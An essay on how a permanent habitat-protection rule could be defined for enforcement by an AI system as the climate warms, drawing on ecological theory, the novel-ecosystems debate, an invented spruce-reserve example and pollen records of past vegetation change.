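# Defining protected ecosystems for machine enforcement in a changing climate

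## What a permanent habitat rule asks a machine to decide

A permanent habitat rule is a law, treaty or private agreement that forbids harm to a natural place and has no end date. Rangers, agencies and courts enforce such rules today. An AI system could one day take over part of their work by monitoring the place, deciding whether someone had broken the rule, and acting on that decision. It would need a definition of what it was protecting, and that definition would have to keep working as a warming climate moved species away from where people first recorded them.

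The *Convention on Biological Diversity*, a 1992 treaty that commits most of the world's states to conserving living nature, defines the basic terms. An ecosystem is a dynamic complex of plants, animals and micro-organisms and their non-living surroundings, "interacting as a functional unit". A habitat is "the place or type of site where an organism or population naturally occurs". The ICCA Consortium's reference page *Protected areas* quotes the treaty's definition of a protected area as a "geographically defined area" that some authority manages for "specific conservation objectives".

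In a stable climate, "habitat", "protected area" and "ecosystem" can all name the same piece of ground, but with warming they can refer to different places. If the spruce in a valley dies back at the bottom and spreads at the top, its habitat has moved, while the protected area stays where the map puts it. Whether the ecosystem has moved, shrunk or turned into another one depends on how large it was taken to be. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecosystem Approach*, a guidance text, points out that the treaty's definition of an ecosystem sets no spatial unit or scale, so a pond and the forest around it both qualify. The definition also describes an ecosystem as "dynamic", so change alone cannot be the harm that a rule forbids.

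### The five parts of a rule

Someone who never met the drafters can apply a rule only if it has five parts: a place, a description of what it protects, a baseline, a breach test and a procedure for revision.

The place a rule protects is the easiest part to write down and the easiest to mistake for the whole rule. London's green belt, a ring of land where planners heavily restrict housing, has clear boundaries and a simple prohibition. Yet Slow Boring's *Farms aren't nature*, a newsletter essay on what conservation law should cover, observes that the land is mostly farms, with some golf courses and sports grounds. A machine could enforce the boundary perfectly even if nobody had settled whether the purpose was to protect wildlife, preserve scenery or limit the city's spread. The boundary and prohibition are enough if the purpose is to stop sprawl, but a rule meant to protect nature also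 needs to describe the nature it protects.

A baseline is the state with which an assessor compares the present. It can be real, such as a survey from the year of designation, or hypothetical, such as an estimate of what the place would look like now if nobody had interfered with it. The choice matters a great deal over long periods, partly because of what ecologists call the shifting baseline, in which each generation compares the present only with what it first knew and so comes to accept a degraded state as normal.

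The breach test determines whether the difference between the baseline and the present violates the rule. It must specify which changes count, how large they must be, and whether their cause matters. If the cause matters, the test also requires attribution, which means deciding how much of a change came from the climate, how much from natural variation, and how much from acts the rule forbids.

A permanent habitat rule needs a procedure for revision because experts quickly change their own wording. In 1994 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the body whose categories governments use to classify reserves, defined a protected area as one "especially dedicated to the protection and maintenance of biological diversity". By 2008 the purpose had become the "long term conservation of nature with associated ecosystem services and cultural values", in the version given in *Protected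 areas* from IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity. *Revised IUCN protected area management categories* calls the changes "subtle but important" and says they took a resolution asking for an update, a task force, rounds of consultation and a policy meeting in Spain. At that pace the definition would be rewritten about twenty times in three centuries, while an enforcing AI with no procedure for revision would still be applying the first version.

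The IUCN definition also never settled the purpose of any one reserve. *Definition of a Protected Area*, an annex that reproduces the 1994 wording, states that in practice the precise purposes of management "differ greatly". It lists purposes including scientific research, wilderness protection, environmental services, tourism and the sustainable use of natural resources. Some of these conflict, since tourism needs paths and car parks, which wilderness protection usually rules out.

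### Discretion, specified or delegated

A rule can lack one of these parts and still work tolerably when people apply it. For example, a ranger enforcing a rule against "damage to the natural character of the forest" may find a new well at the forest's edge. The ranger will ask how much water the well takes, consider the last few dry summers, and perhaps call a colleague before deciding. The landowner can appeal, and the next ranger may decide differently. The ranger's judgment supplies the missing baseline and breach test in each case, and a mistake affects roughly one ranger's district.

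An enforcing AI has that discretion only if somebody provides it. Drafters can specify it in advance, as numbers and lists, or delegate it by letting the system work out what "natural character" means.

Specification fails when a machine applies the rule too literally. Suppose spruce cover may not fall by more than ten percentage points in a decade. A developer could draw water slowly enough to stay within the limit until no spruce remained, while a landowner who lost fifteen points of cover to a storm in one night would be in violation despite having done nothing wrong. Delegation fails when the system misinterprets the rule. Its interpretation depends on its training, and the people who could have corrected it may have died a century earlier. With either approach, an error repeats in every reserve under the same system at the same time.

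Machines have some advantages over human officials. A machine can store every survey since designation, so it need not suffer from a shifting baseline, and it can apply the same test to rich and poor landowners. Delegating to a system that understood both the ecology and the drafters' intentions could well work better than relying on a crude numerical threshold and a tired official. Vagueness does more harm with a machine than with an official mainly where nobody can easily overrule the machine, which is nearly the case when a rule is permanent and enforces itself.

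### Preserves on 99% of the world

The question has become less remote since July 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors released *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies the course of advanced AI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race, and humanity delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, until 2040. The economy still grows enormously. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the project's announcement.

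To accommodate that growth, the scenario divides the Earth's surface into three kinds of area by 2036. Industrial zones contain mines the size of canyons and factories with no people in them. Arcologies are vast residential towers in natural surroundings. The remaining 99% of the world consists of "Historic & Nature Preserves". Yosemite, Paris and New York look "basically the same as they did in 2025, or 1995 for that matter", though with many more tourists.

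That phrase gives a loose description and two baselines thirty years apart, as if the baselines were interchangeable. They may be for a Paris boulevard, but a forest in a warming climate can change enough in thirty years for the difference to matter. A machine ordered to keep the forest as it was would need to know which year to use.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, asks "What is conserved, in what order, for what purpose" and finds no answer in the scenario. It compares the scenario's 99% with the 18.43% of the globe now under natural protection and the international goal of 30% by 2030. The comparison is loose because the scenario's preserves include whole cities, but the difference is large on any count.

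The essay then considers two ways the preserves could come about. People might simply move to the arcologies once economic activity elsewhere dries up. Buildings would then rot, and places like Yosemite would lose the upkeep of paths and animal populations that keeps them recognisable. The result would be a mass rewilding that nobody chose and whose value is unclear. Alternatively, governments might negotiate the preserves, in which case someone must decide who moves, whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse, and which period's landscape to keep. The essay argues that if the market makes these decisions, the richest communities will impose their own picture of the past. It also argues that AI is unlikely to solve the problems in either case, since much of the knowledge about looking after a place exists only in local practice, and some communities would refuse to hand it over.

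Commenters raised practical objections. One thought that even very advanced AI would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, so land would not run short, and answered the worry about labour with "more AI". That reasonably addresses who would do the work, but not what the work is for. The same commenter agreed that the sources of value need separating, but said people rarely do it because tourism, services such as clean air, the value of a thing's mere existence and the value of keeping options open all overlap, and because building a coalition behind conservation has historically taken strange compromises. If that is right, vagueness is often what gets a protective rule adopted, and drafters cannot remove all of it to make the rule usable by a machine without losing some supporters.

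*AI 2040* might answer by delegating these decisions to AIs. Its supplement on the government of space says that working out the exact bounds of a ban on torture or slavery might take real reflection by a superintelligence. When a reader pressed the point on the Alignment Forum, a co-author replied that the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, which leaves open whether they will be. A ban on torture also has an advantage over a rule about forests, because the victim can usually tell the judge that something is wrong.

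How much to rely on the 99% figure is a separate question. The AI Futures Project presents its plan as a recommendation and the plan's effects as predictions. The preserves seem to be one of those effects, which may be why no rule comes with them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan's politics read a bit like a fairy tale. But smaller versions of the problem can arise before any such plan is adopted. *Unlocking AI's transformative potential to protect and restore nature* (Brandt and Dasgupta, 2025) describes Global Forest Watch, a free system that monitors the world's forests in near real time. Revkin's *Good News for Earth* recalls how Global Fishing Watch used machine learning to spot vessel movements that hint at illegal catches. People still judge what these systems detect. Some writers expect that advanced AI could hold a goal steady for very long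 periods, which would preserve even a bad definition.

### Six candidate definitions

Six definitions of what a permanent rule protects are worth testing. The simplest is a fixed place. The rule covers whatever lies inside a line on the map and forbids certain acts there. The second is a historical list of species, under which the rule protects the plants and animals that surveyors found at designation. The third is an ecosystem type, a class of ecosystems that share species, physical setting and processes. Under this definition, the rule sets a threshold for collapse, the point at which a place loses its defining features and becomes a different type.

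Ecological integrity is a broader measure of how closely the composition, structure and processes of a place match a reference state. A looser version measures only function, such as whether the forest still holds water and stores carbon. Under a standard of freedom from human interference, compliance depends on the cause of a change rather than the condition of the place, so a natural fire is acceptable and a bulldozer is not. The last candidate protects a range of elevations, soils, and wet and dry ground, and keeps routes open between them so that species can move, without prescribing which species live where.

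Several of these match purposes on IUCN's old list. Wilderness protection corresponds to freedom from interference, and environmental services correspond to function. They also depend on the five parts of a rule to different degrees. A species list depends entirely on its baseline. Freedom from interference hardly needs a baseline but depends heavily on attribution. Physical variety needs a baseline too, but a convenient one, since hills change far more slowly than forests.

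### An invented spruce reserve

In an invented example, spruce covers 60% of a reserve 20 km across when the reserve is designated. Fifty years later, spruce covers 30%. Warming alone would have left 40%. A project that the rule forbids caused the rest of the loss by taking water from the reserve.

Measured against the survey from the year of designation, the reserve's spruce cover has fallen by half, from 60% to 30%. Measured against the hypothetical baseline of 40%, the project removed 10 percentage points, a quarter of the spruce that would otherwise be standing, and the climate accounts for the other 20 points lost since designation. If the baseline resets every decade and cover fell evenly, by 6 points a decade, the decline would never have broken the rule against losing more than ten points in a decade.

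The figure of 10 points depends on counting the project's damage after the warming's. Suppose that in an unchanged climate the same pumping would have cut cover only from 60% to 57%. Counting the project first would then put its damage at 3 points. The other 7 come from the pumping and the heat acting together, because the heat had already weakened the trees, and a breach test has to assign responsibility for them. A real enforcing AI would also have only a model's estimate of the 40% figure. If that estimate ran from 25% to 55%, an observed 30% would fall inside the range and could not by itself show that the project had killed any trees.

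The six definitions give these findings in year fifty:

| What the rule protects | What the enforcing AI checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed place | Forbidden acts inside the boundary | Breach if the ban on taking water reaches the spot where the pumps stand; the lost spruce is irrelevant |
| A historical list of species | Presence, or abundance, of each listed species | No breach on presence, since spruce survives; on abundance, a breach that includes the climate's 20 points |
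| An ecosystem type | Whether spruce cover has passed the collapse threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| Integrity or function | Distance from a reference state, or work done by the forest | Large loss against 60%, smaller against 40%; perhaps none in function if other trees have filled the gaps |
| Freedom from human interference | Human causes of change | Breach, whatever the spruce has done |
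| Physical variety and room to move | Terrain, soils, wet ground, open routes | Breach if the pumping dried out the wet ground; the lost spruce alone does not count |

If the collapse threshold is 20% spruce cover, the enforcing AI would find no collapse and might let the pumps run. If it is 35%, the forest has collapsed, and it would not have done so from warming alone, without the project. If it is 45%, the forest would have collapsed even without the project, and the project's owners could argue that they had harmed an ecosystem already lost.

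A standard of freedom from interference gives the clearest finding, but it has its own problems. If people caused the warming, the 20 points attributed to the climate also count as interference, and no reserve on Earth meets the standard. If the drafters exempt the climate, the enforcing AI must again separate its effects from those of the pumping whenever the pumps are hidden and the dying trees are the only sign. The AI also could not replant the spruce, because replanting is interference.

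## Arguments over what makes an ecosystem the same one, and when it has become a new one

In the hypothetical spruce reserve, six definitions led to different findings about the same dying trees. A rule against harming an ecosystem also assumes that the reserve contains one, and that it can survive or fail to survive. Botanists in the early twentieth century disagreed about whether such a thing exists. Some thought a plant community was a real unit, as an animal is, while others thought the term was a convenient name for plants that happened to grow together. The drafters of a habitat rule take a side in this argument, usually without noticing, because nobody can tell whether an ecosystem has survived a change without some idea of what survival means.

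### An organism, a coincidence or a physical system

Frederic Clements, an American botanist, held the boldest view, that vegetation is an organism. His theory described succession, the sequence in which one set of plants replaces another on the same ground. Bare rock or open water passes through several stages and ends as a climax, a lasting vegetation that suits the regional climate. Clements saw the climax as the adult organism and the earlier stages as something like larvae. On this view, succession could only run forwards, as growing up does.

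A rule based on this theory would be well suited to machine enforcement. The enforcing AI would measure the climate, look up the corresponding climax, and check whether the vegetation had reached it or was developing toward it. Shrubs on burnt ground would count as a young forest, so a natural fire would not violate the rule. Warming complicates this scheme but does not make it unworkable. Clements expected the belts of vegetation near an ice sheet to move across the continent together, in the same order, as the ice advanced or retreated. If he was right, the spruce forest is a single organism that moves, and it would make sense for the protected boundary to move with it.

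Gleason (1926), in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association*, thought that theories of this kind went far beyond what had been observed. His example was the forest on the Mississippi flood plain in Minnesota, where one mile looks just like the next. Further downstream a few new species appear and a few old ones drop out, too few in any short stretch to matter, but after several hundred miles the flora has changed almost completely. No ecologist would put the two ends in the same community, but there is no sensible place along the river to draw a line between them.

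Gleason explained plant communities by only two causes, the movement of seeds and the conditions where they land. Most seeds travel a short way, a few travel far, and they grow wherever conditions suit them. He imagined a set of new ponds in farmland, all with the same conditions. Wind and water birds bring cattails to some, bulrushes to another and irises to another, and within three or four years the ponds look different although their surroundings are the same. As they silt up, one may become a willow thicket and another a small meadow, depending on which seeds arrive at the right moment. Large uniform forests arise where the same supply of seeds has had a long time to spread across the same conditions. Gleason therefore called an association, the botanists' word for a recognisable plant community, "merely a coincidence".

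*H.A. Gleason and the Individualistic Hypothesis Revisited* (2002) argues that Gleason is often misread as calling a community a random collection. He held that the environment sorts the species that arrive. He also insisted that associations exist, since one can walk over them and measure them, and denied only that their members belong together.

On Gleason's view, a species list is a poor basis for a permanent rule. It records which species overlapped on the day of the survey, and he warned that even a definition drawn from the most careful analysis of a community might be wrong the following year. As the climate warms, each species on the list will leave at its own speed and in its own direction. The same group will probably not reassemble further uphill, and the fossil record contains communities with no modern counterpart. An AI that enforced the list would be trying to preserve a chance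 overlap. On this view, the drafters would do better to protect the two causes of that overlap, the physical conditions and the supply of seeds. But many of the seeds come from outside the boundary, where a reserve's rules usually have no force.

Tansley (1935) proposed the word "ecosystem" in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, while disputing the view of John Phillips, a follower of Clements, that a plant community is an organism. He conceded that a mature community resembles one in some ways, and accepted the term "quasi-organism". But he thought the basic unit had to include the soil and climate along with the living things, because they all act on one another and so form one system in the physicist's sense. These systems come in many sizes, and they overlap and interlock, so he considered picking one out for study "partly artificial", though he saw no other way to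 proceed.

If the climate is part of an ecosystem, then a change of climate changes the ecosystem itself. Tansley concluded that a marked change of climate must destroy a region's ecosystem and put another in its place. The belts of vegetation may shift as a whole, as Clements supposed, or many may vanish if an entire continent dries out or freezes. A rule that forbade the destruction of an ecosystem in this sense would fail under enough warming, however well everyone behaved. Moving the boundary would not solve the problem, because when spruce establishes itself further up the valley, the old soil and bedrock, which were also parts of the system, stay behind.

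He accepted that an ecosystem's equilibrium is never perfect and that minor changes can occur without destroying it. Some vegetation that looks stable may have been changing too slowly for observers to notice. But he gave no figure for how much change is too much, and admitted that the means of measuring instability were still rudimentary. An enforcing AI needs that figure to apply his definition.

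### Same species, same work or an unbroken history

Kurt Jax, Clive Jones and Steward Pickett argued in *The Self-Identity of Ecological Units* (1998) that whether a unit has persisted depends on how the ecologist defined it, for example by a boundary on the ground or by processes, and with loose or tight connections among its parts. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Plaza and the Pendulum* (2003) that any general theory of ecosystems must state the conditions under which a system remains the same one through time, and he counted this among the theory's main obstacles. If Jax and his colleagues are right, two ecologists using different definitions can disagree about whether a forest survived without either being mistaken. Researchers can handle this by stating their definitions, but the drafters of a permanent rule have to commit to one.

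The reasons to identify an ecosystem by its species are mostly practical. Species have names, surveyors can find them, and most people who want to save a forest have particular trees and animals in mind. An AI with cameras and DNA samples could check a species list every week.

The gradual change along the Mississippi can also happen over time in one place, and slow replacement of this kind defeats the check. Suppose a reserve holds 200 plant species and newcomers replace 1% of the species present each year. An AI that compares each survey with the last one will find a 99% match every year. After a century about 73 of the original species will remain, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.37, and after three centuries about ten. Comparing each survey with the original list avoids the shifting baseline, but someone must then pick the percentage at which the ecosystem ended, because nothing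 in the forest itself marks it.

Vegetation that is soon replaced is also hard to classify. Gleason describes a beech and maple forest in northern Michigan after loggers have felled it and fires have burned the clearing. Fireweed, raspberries and elder take over for a few years, until beech and maple saplings grow above them. He calls it "a purely arbitrary decision" whether these plants are a separate community or an early phase of the forest. Everyone would call them a community if they lasted long enough, and they might well last if loggers cleared all the forest close enough to supply seed. The status of a clearing can therefore depend on what people do to land miles away.

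Function looks like a better basis for defining an ecosystem as the climate warms, since species can then come and go. Jay Odenbaugh, a philosopher of biology, defended this approach in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2007). He defined a community by the interactions among its populations. He argued that gradual changes in species along a slope, and the break-up of old communities in the fossil record, are evidence against communities as fixed sets of species but not against communities as interacting populations. He thought that ecosystems could be real in the same way. Under such a definition, the spruce reserve could lose its spruce to pine and remain the same ecosystem, provided the pine fed, sheltered and shaded other species much as the spruce had.

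The North American prairie provides a counterexample. Phillips wanted to distinguish grazing by wild bison, which belonged to the natural community, from grazing by livestock, which people had introduced. Tansley replied that grazing heavy enough to keep out woody plants has essentially the same effect wherever it occurs. That seems right as ecology, but as a test for breaches it would let a rancher replace the bison with cattle. Tansley did note that herders kill predators and may feed their animals partly elsewhere, so that the dung brings in nutrients from outside. A longer list of functions that included predation and nutrient flow would therefore detect the change to ranching. But each added function narrows the set of species that can perform them all, so a list detailed enough to exclude cattle may also exclude species that arrive as the climate changes.

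A third way to identify an ecosystem is by its past. *Herding Katz*, a paper for the journal *Environmental Values*, examines the philosopher Eric Katz's attack on rewilding, the practice of returning land to natural processes with as little management as possible. Katz cares about the "trajectory of the autonomous development" of a particular forest. The paper calls this diachronic wildness and distinguishes it from synchronic wildness, the degree to which a place runs itself now. When loggers fell an ancient forest, they end a history that nobody can restart, and trees planted afterwards in the same positions would make a copy of the forest.

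Judging an ecosystem's identity by its history has an advantage for a rule that must still work after the climate changes. It allows any change of species or function, however large, if the change arose from the forest's own processes. Tansley had already drawn a similar distinction between autogenic change, in which plants alter their surroundings and so make them suitable for their successors, and allogenic change, which something external drives. He also thought that a catastrophe ends a succession. If elephants wreck a forest and a volcano later buries the regrowth, the plants that colonise the ash begin a new succession.

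Yet he believed that both autogenic and allogenic causes contribute to every succession, so "self-directed" is a matter of degree. External causes are also not the same as human ones, as the elephants show. And because people are causing the warming, the historical criterion has the same problem as a ban on human interference. *The abandonment of the ideal of wilderness* (Arias, 2024) collects evidence of how little has escaped human influence, including an estimate that erosion caused by people now rivals that of wind, water, glaciers and volcanoes combined. If only large influences break the history of a place, the drafters need a way to measure size, which brings back the problem that the historical criterion was supposed to avoid.

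The hardest case for the historical criterion is the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve that *Herding Katz* discusses. Engineers reclaimed the land from the sea in the 1960s. Declining bird species settled in the wetland, and in the following decades the ecologist Frans Vera introduced hardy horses, and cattle bred to imitate the extinct aurochs. Managers have since had to shoot some animals and feed others in lean winters. Katz regards the reserve as an artefact because people designed it for a purpose, and he thinks no length of time can change that. His test would require an enforcing AI to treat the place as an artefact even after five centuries without a human visitor, which seems too strict.

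The paper's answer is that people who rewild land can aim for more autonomy in the present without pretending to recover the lost past. This works for the Oostvaardersplassen, where managers could do less. But if autonomy were the only test in a permanent rule, an owner could fell an ancient forest, abandon a field of the same size and claim that the total amount of wildness had recovered. A workable rule would use a place's history to decide whether someone has destroyed something irreplaceable, and its present autonomy to decide whether a damaged place is recovering.

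Katz's objection also applies to the guardian. He finds it paradoxical that people interfere with nature to free it from interference. An AI that culls deer and waters seedlings to keep a reserve wild is carrying out a human design, and over three centuries the reserve's history would gradually become a history of the AI's decisions.

### The dispute over novel ecosystems

Some places have changed so much that they fail all of these tests. In *Novel ecosystems* (2006), the ecologist Richard Hobbs and colleagues gave such places a name and two defining features. First, the species occur in new combinations, which may change how the system works. Second, people brought the combination about, deliberately or by accident, but do not have to maintain it. This excludes a wheat field, which would disappear without the farmer, but includes some forests in Puerto Rico, where introduced trees colonised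 worn-out farmland and native trees later grew up beneath them.

Hobbs, Eric Higgs and James Harris added a scale in 2009 for how far an ecosystem has changed. A historical ecosystem keeps its old features. A hybrid has lost some of them but could get them back. A novel ecosystem has crossed a threshold, after which return is impossible or at least impractical. The idea of a threshold comes from cases such as shallow lakes. Fertiliser running off farmland can turn a clear lake murky, and the water may stay murky even when the inflow falls back to its old level, because the plants that kept it clear have died. The scale was meant to persuade managers with little money to stop trying to restore ecosystems that were beyond recovery and to consider what the existing ones had to offer.

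Carolina Murcia and colleagues (2014) rejected the category in *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept*. One of them, James Aronson, had co-authored the 2006 paper. They objected that nobody had identified the thresholds beyond which an ecosystem cannot recover. Without a tested criterion, such an ecosystem cannot be told apart from one that nobody has seriously tried to restore, and in many cases the obstacle is a lack of money or political will. They also feared that the label would encourage governments and companies to give up on restoration or avoid paying for it.

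Hobbs, Higgs and Harris replied in the same year, in a paper whose subtitle asked whether novel ecosystems were a "concept or inconvenient reality". They argued that transformed places exist whatever ecologists call them, and that recognising one does not rule out restoring it. The critics responded that the label was spreading confusion.

The reply is fairly convincing as advice to a manager with a budget for the coming year, because a successor can reverse a decision to write off a wetland too early. The critics' point about thresholds carries more weight when the rule is permanent. If "impractical" depends on cost, a threshold set in a poor decade will still permit neglect when there is more money for restoration. That matters a good deal if advanced AI makes people as wealthy as the scenario in *AI 2040* supposes, since they could then afford to restore much that is now too expensive.

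How much land novel ecosystems cover is also uncertain. Estimates of about a third of the ice-free surface rest largely on maps of land use. Erle Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *Anthropogenic transformation of the biomes, 1700 to 2000*, combined global data on population and land use and found that people had turned 39% of the ice-free land into farms and settlements by 2000. A further 37% had no such use but lay embedded in farmed and settled regions. A map of this kind records what people were doing nearby, but not which species were present or whether any of the land has passed a point of no return. It therefore can't establish that the embedded land is novel, even though people have surrounded and altered it without managing it.

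Arias recounts a wider version of this quarrel, in which Ellis told conservationists that nature is gone and that they live on a "used planet". The biologist Edward O. Wilson objected in 2016 that people who talked this way were abandoning the effort to save what remained. Twenty years earlier, the historian William Cronon had warned of the opposite danger, that if only untouched nature deserves protection and none is left, then nothing deserves it. Both worries apply to an enforcing AI, because it would soon have nothing to protect if it protected only unaltered places, and it could not forbid any damage if it accepted every alteration.

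Some later work treats novelty as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no label. Volker Radeloff and colleagues (2015), in *The rise of novelty in ecosystems*, proposed measuring it as the distance between an ecosystem and a chosen reference. This removes the need to prove a threshold but again requires a baseline, and ecologists do not agree on one. Arias notes that IUCN's list of threatened species refers back to the year 1500, while some ecologists want stand-ins for the large animals of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. He adds that rewilding projects deliberately create novel ecosystems while still using natural history as a guide.

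The aims of restoration professionals have also changed. According to the history of restoration that *Herding Katz* draws on, fidelity to the past became a widespread goal only in the 1980s, and by 2002 the Society for Ecological Restoration defined restoration as "assisting the recovery" of a damaged ecosystem, without specifying what had to recover. So rules written in 1990 and 2005 could have given an AI quite different instructions about the same marsh.

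### Reclassifying the spruce reserve

In the invented reserve, spruce cover had fallen from 60% to 30% by year fifty. Without the pumps, warming would have reduced it to 40%. Suppose that spruce can no longer regenerate once its cover falls below 25%, because the open ground dries out and the seedlings die. If the decline continues at six points a decade, the forest will cross that threshold in about year 58. With warming alone, at four points a decade, it would have crossed in about year 88.

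An AI enforcing a rule that has no category for new ecosystems would find a breach in year fifty and rightly order the owners to stop the pumps. But it would also keep the spruce forest as its standard forever. If its baseline is the original survey, then in year 150 it will still be ordering people to plant spruce in a valley too warm for it, and perhaps to clear away the birch and pine that have grown there since, so the order will no longer protect anything living in the reserve.

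With the category, the AI can stop protecting the spruce and start protecting the birch and pine. But if reclassification also ends the breach, the project's owners pay less the faster they destroy the spruce forest. Suppose they are fined one million dollars a year for as long as the reserve counts as a spruce forest that they are harming, and nothing afterwards. At the present rate of loss, the forest reaches the threshold after about eight more years, and they pay about eight million dollars. If they pump enough water to double that rate, it reaches the threshold in about four years, and they pay about four million. A landowner with no interest in the water might do the same to be rid of the rule.

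The solution is to decide separately what the AI should protect from now on and what the owners owe. What the AI protects can change when the ecosystem does, but the owners should not owe less because the damage became permanent. A reasonable measure of what they owe is how much sooner they caused the loss, here about 29 years of spruce forest that would otherwise have stood. The AI could charge them for those years and still stop planting spruce.

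That figure is at least as uncertain as the model behind it. If the estimate of what warming alone would have left in year fifty runs from 25% to 55%, as before, then warming alone would have brought the forest to the threshold somewhere between year 50 and year 350. The project could be responsible for almost three centuries of lost forest or for none. These dates also depend on a crude straight-line projection. The drafters would have to decide in advance whether to resolve the uncertainty in favor of the project or the forest. If they favor the project, the incentive to destroy the place quickly returns.

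The objection that Murcia and her colleagues raised also applies here, because the example assumes the 25% threshold. An AI in a real reserve would have to test it. It could refuse to reclassify any place until somebody had removed the pressure and waited to see whether the old community returned. A machine that lasts for centuries could wait longer than a researcher with a three-year grant. But the spruce might need forty years to show a recovery, so a trial that began in year 58 would end in year 98, a decade after warming alone would have pushed the forest below the threshold. A failed recovery would then prove very little about the pumps. To separate the effects of pumping and warming, the AI would need a similar forest nearby where nobody had pumped water, and the drafters would have had to set that forest aside at the start.

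## What fossil and historical records show about how long ecosystems last

Clements expected whole belts of vegetation to move together when the climate changed, while Gleason expected each species to move independently. The end of the last ice age provides a natural test of these predictions. The ice sheets were largest about 21,000 years ago, and plants left traces of where they moved as the ice retreated.

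### How researchers read a lake bed

Most of those traces are pollen. Wind carries the grains onto lakes and bogs, where they sink into the mud, and their tough walls can survive for tens of thousands of years. A researcher drives a tube into the lake bed to pull up a column of sediment, cuts thin slices from it, dissolves nearly everything except the pollen, and identifies several hundred grains from each slice under a microscope. A laboratory dates a slice by measuring the radioactive carbon left in twigs or seeds buried with it. Half of that carbon decays every 5,730 years, so after about 50,000 years too little remains to measure. Researchers usually date only some of the slices and estimate the ages of those in between.

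The percentages of pollen in the mud differ from the percentages of trees on the shore. *Quadrat soil pollen signal reflects plant important values in forests and shrublands* (2024) attributes the difference to how much pollen each plant produces, how far it travels and how it settles. Suppose a valley is half pine and half spruce, and pine sheds four times as much pollen for the same cover. The mud will hold 80% pine pollen and 20% spruce pollen. Dividing each percentage by the plant's relative pollen productivity gives 20 parts of each, which matches the even split. But if pine shed only twice as much, the same pollen percentages would indicate a forest that was two-thirds pine.

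Pollen also often identifies plants only to the genus. Spruce pollen from the last ice age is common in the lower Mississippi valley, and it looks like ordinary spruce pollen. Stephen Jackson and Chengyu Weng examined the cones and needles buried with it and found that much of the pollen came from a species that has since died out. An enforcing AI that relied on pollen alone would have missed this extinction.

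The largest limitation is coarse resolution in time. *Floristic diversity and its relationships with human land use varied regionally* (2024) used 1,763 pollen records from the past 11,700 years, with about 36 slices in each. A record with that many slices covering the whole period has one about every 320 years, so the fifty-year history of the invented reserve would fit between two slices. Some lakes lay down a visible layer every year, which allows much finer dating, but they are uncommon.

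### Forests with no living counterpart

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the American palaeoecologist Margaret Davis compared pollen records from across eastern North America. She mapped when each kind of tree's pollen first became common at each site and calculated how fast the tree's range had spread. Chestnut advanced by about 100 metres a year and some pines by about 400. Hickory reached southern Connecticut about 5,000 years ago and chestnut only about 2,000 years ago. So the mixture of oak, hickory and chestnut there had existed for perhaps ten generations of trees when an imported fungus killed nearly all the mature chestnuts in the early twentieth century.

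Davis's estimates of how fast trees spread are probably too high. A few trees growing close to the ice would have left too little pollen to notice, and a range that spreads from such outposts has less ground to cover. In 2005, Jason McLachlan and colleagues found genetic signs of these outposts in living beech and red maple, and estimated that the trees had spread at less than 100 metres a year. If they are right, forests are less able to keep up with warming than Davis's maps suggested. The finding that tree species moved separately still holds at these lower speeds, and it favours Gleason's view.

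Tree species that migrate separately can form combinations that no longer occur. Between about 17,000 and 12,000 years ago, spruce in the American Midwest grew with ash and hornbeam in proportions that no forest has today. John Williams and Stephen Jackson reviewed the evidence for such communities in 2007 and linked them to climates that also have no modern match, with a larger difference between summer and winter temperatures than today.

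To test whether a fossil plant community has a modern counterpart, researchers compare its pollen with a large collection of modern pollen samples. A common measure takes the square root of each plant's share in the two samples, squares the difference between the roots, and adds up the results for all plants. The total is 0 for identical samples and 2 for samples with no plant in common. If even the nearest modern sample scores above a chosen cutoff, the community is classified as having no modern counterpart. The measure changes little in response to some shifts that would alarm a conservationist. A shift from 60% spruce and 40% birch to 30% spruce and 70% birch would score only about 0.09.

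The modern vegetation samples used for comparison with fossils can also mislead. *A novel approach for quantitatively distinguishing between anthropogenic and natural effects* (2024) explains that the more people have altered vegetation, the further it departs from the pattern that temperature and rainfall would produce. A fossil forest may therefore lack a modern counterpart because farmers cleared the last forest of its kind.

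Climate may not be the whole cause either. In 2009, Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues reported that large plant-eating animals had declined around an Indiana lake before the unusual forests appeared. They tracked the animals' abundance by counting spores of a dung fungus in the lake's sediment. With fewer animals eating them, trees such as ash may have spread more easily. If hunters caused the decline, which researchers still dispute, people helped create even these forests.

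### How often new communities appear

Staples and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence patterns of locally novel plant communities*, searched 2,135 pollen series covering the last 25,000 years for communities that were new to their own site. New communities appeared about three times as often during the 8,000 years of warming after the ice age as during the ice age, mostly at high latitudes. The rate in the last 200 years already matches that of the warming period, but the recent cases cluster at middle latitudes near dense human populations and do not track recent warming closely. An enforcing AI that attributed every recent new community to climate change would therefore usually be wrong so far.

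Vegetation's response to climate also varies from place to place. *Differing climatic mechanisms control transient and accumulated vegetation novelty* compares pollen with simulated climates in Europe and eastern North America since the height of the last ice age. On both continents, unusual climates best predicted the vegetation novelty that built up over the whole period. Over shorter steps, European vegetation changed less, and its relationship to climate was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A model trained on American forests might therefore fail in European ones.

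The longest record, of fossil marine plankton, covers the last 66 million years. Pandolfi, Staples and Kiessling (2020) used it in *The rise and fall of novel ecological communities* to study novel communities, which Pandolfi defines in *New species assemblages cause local extinctions* (2020) as those whose mix of species differs from any observed earlier at the same site. Such communities were rare, but when one emerged, species were up to four times as likely as usual to disappear from the site. Species losses and gains were about equally likely. A novel community was also five times more likely than chance would predict to turn into another novel community.

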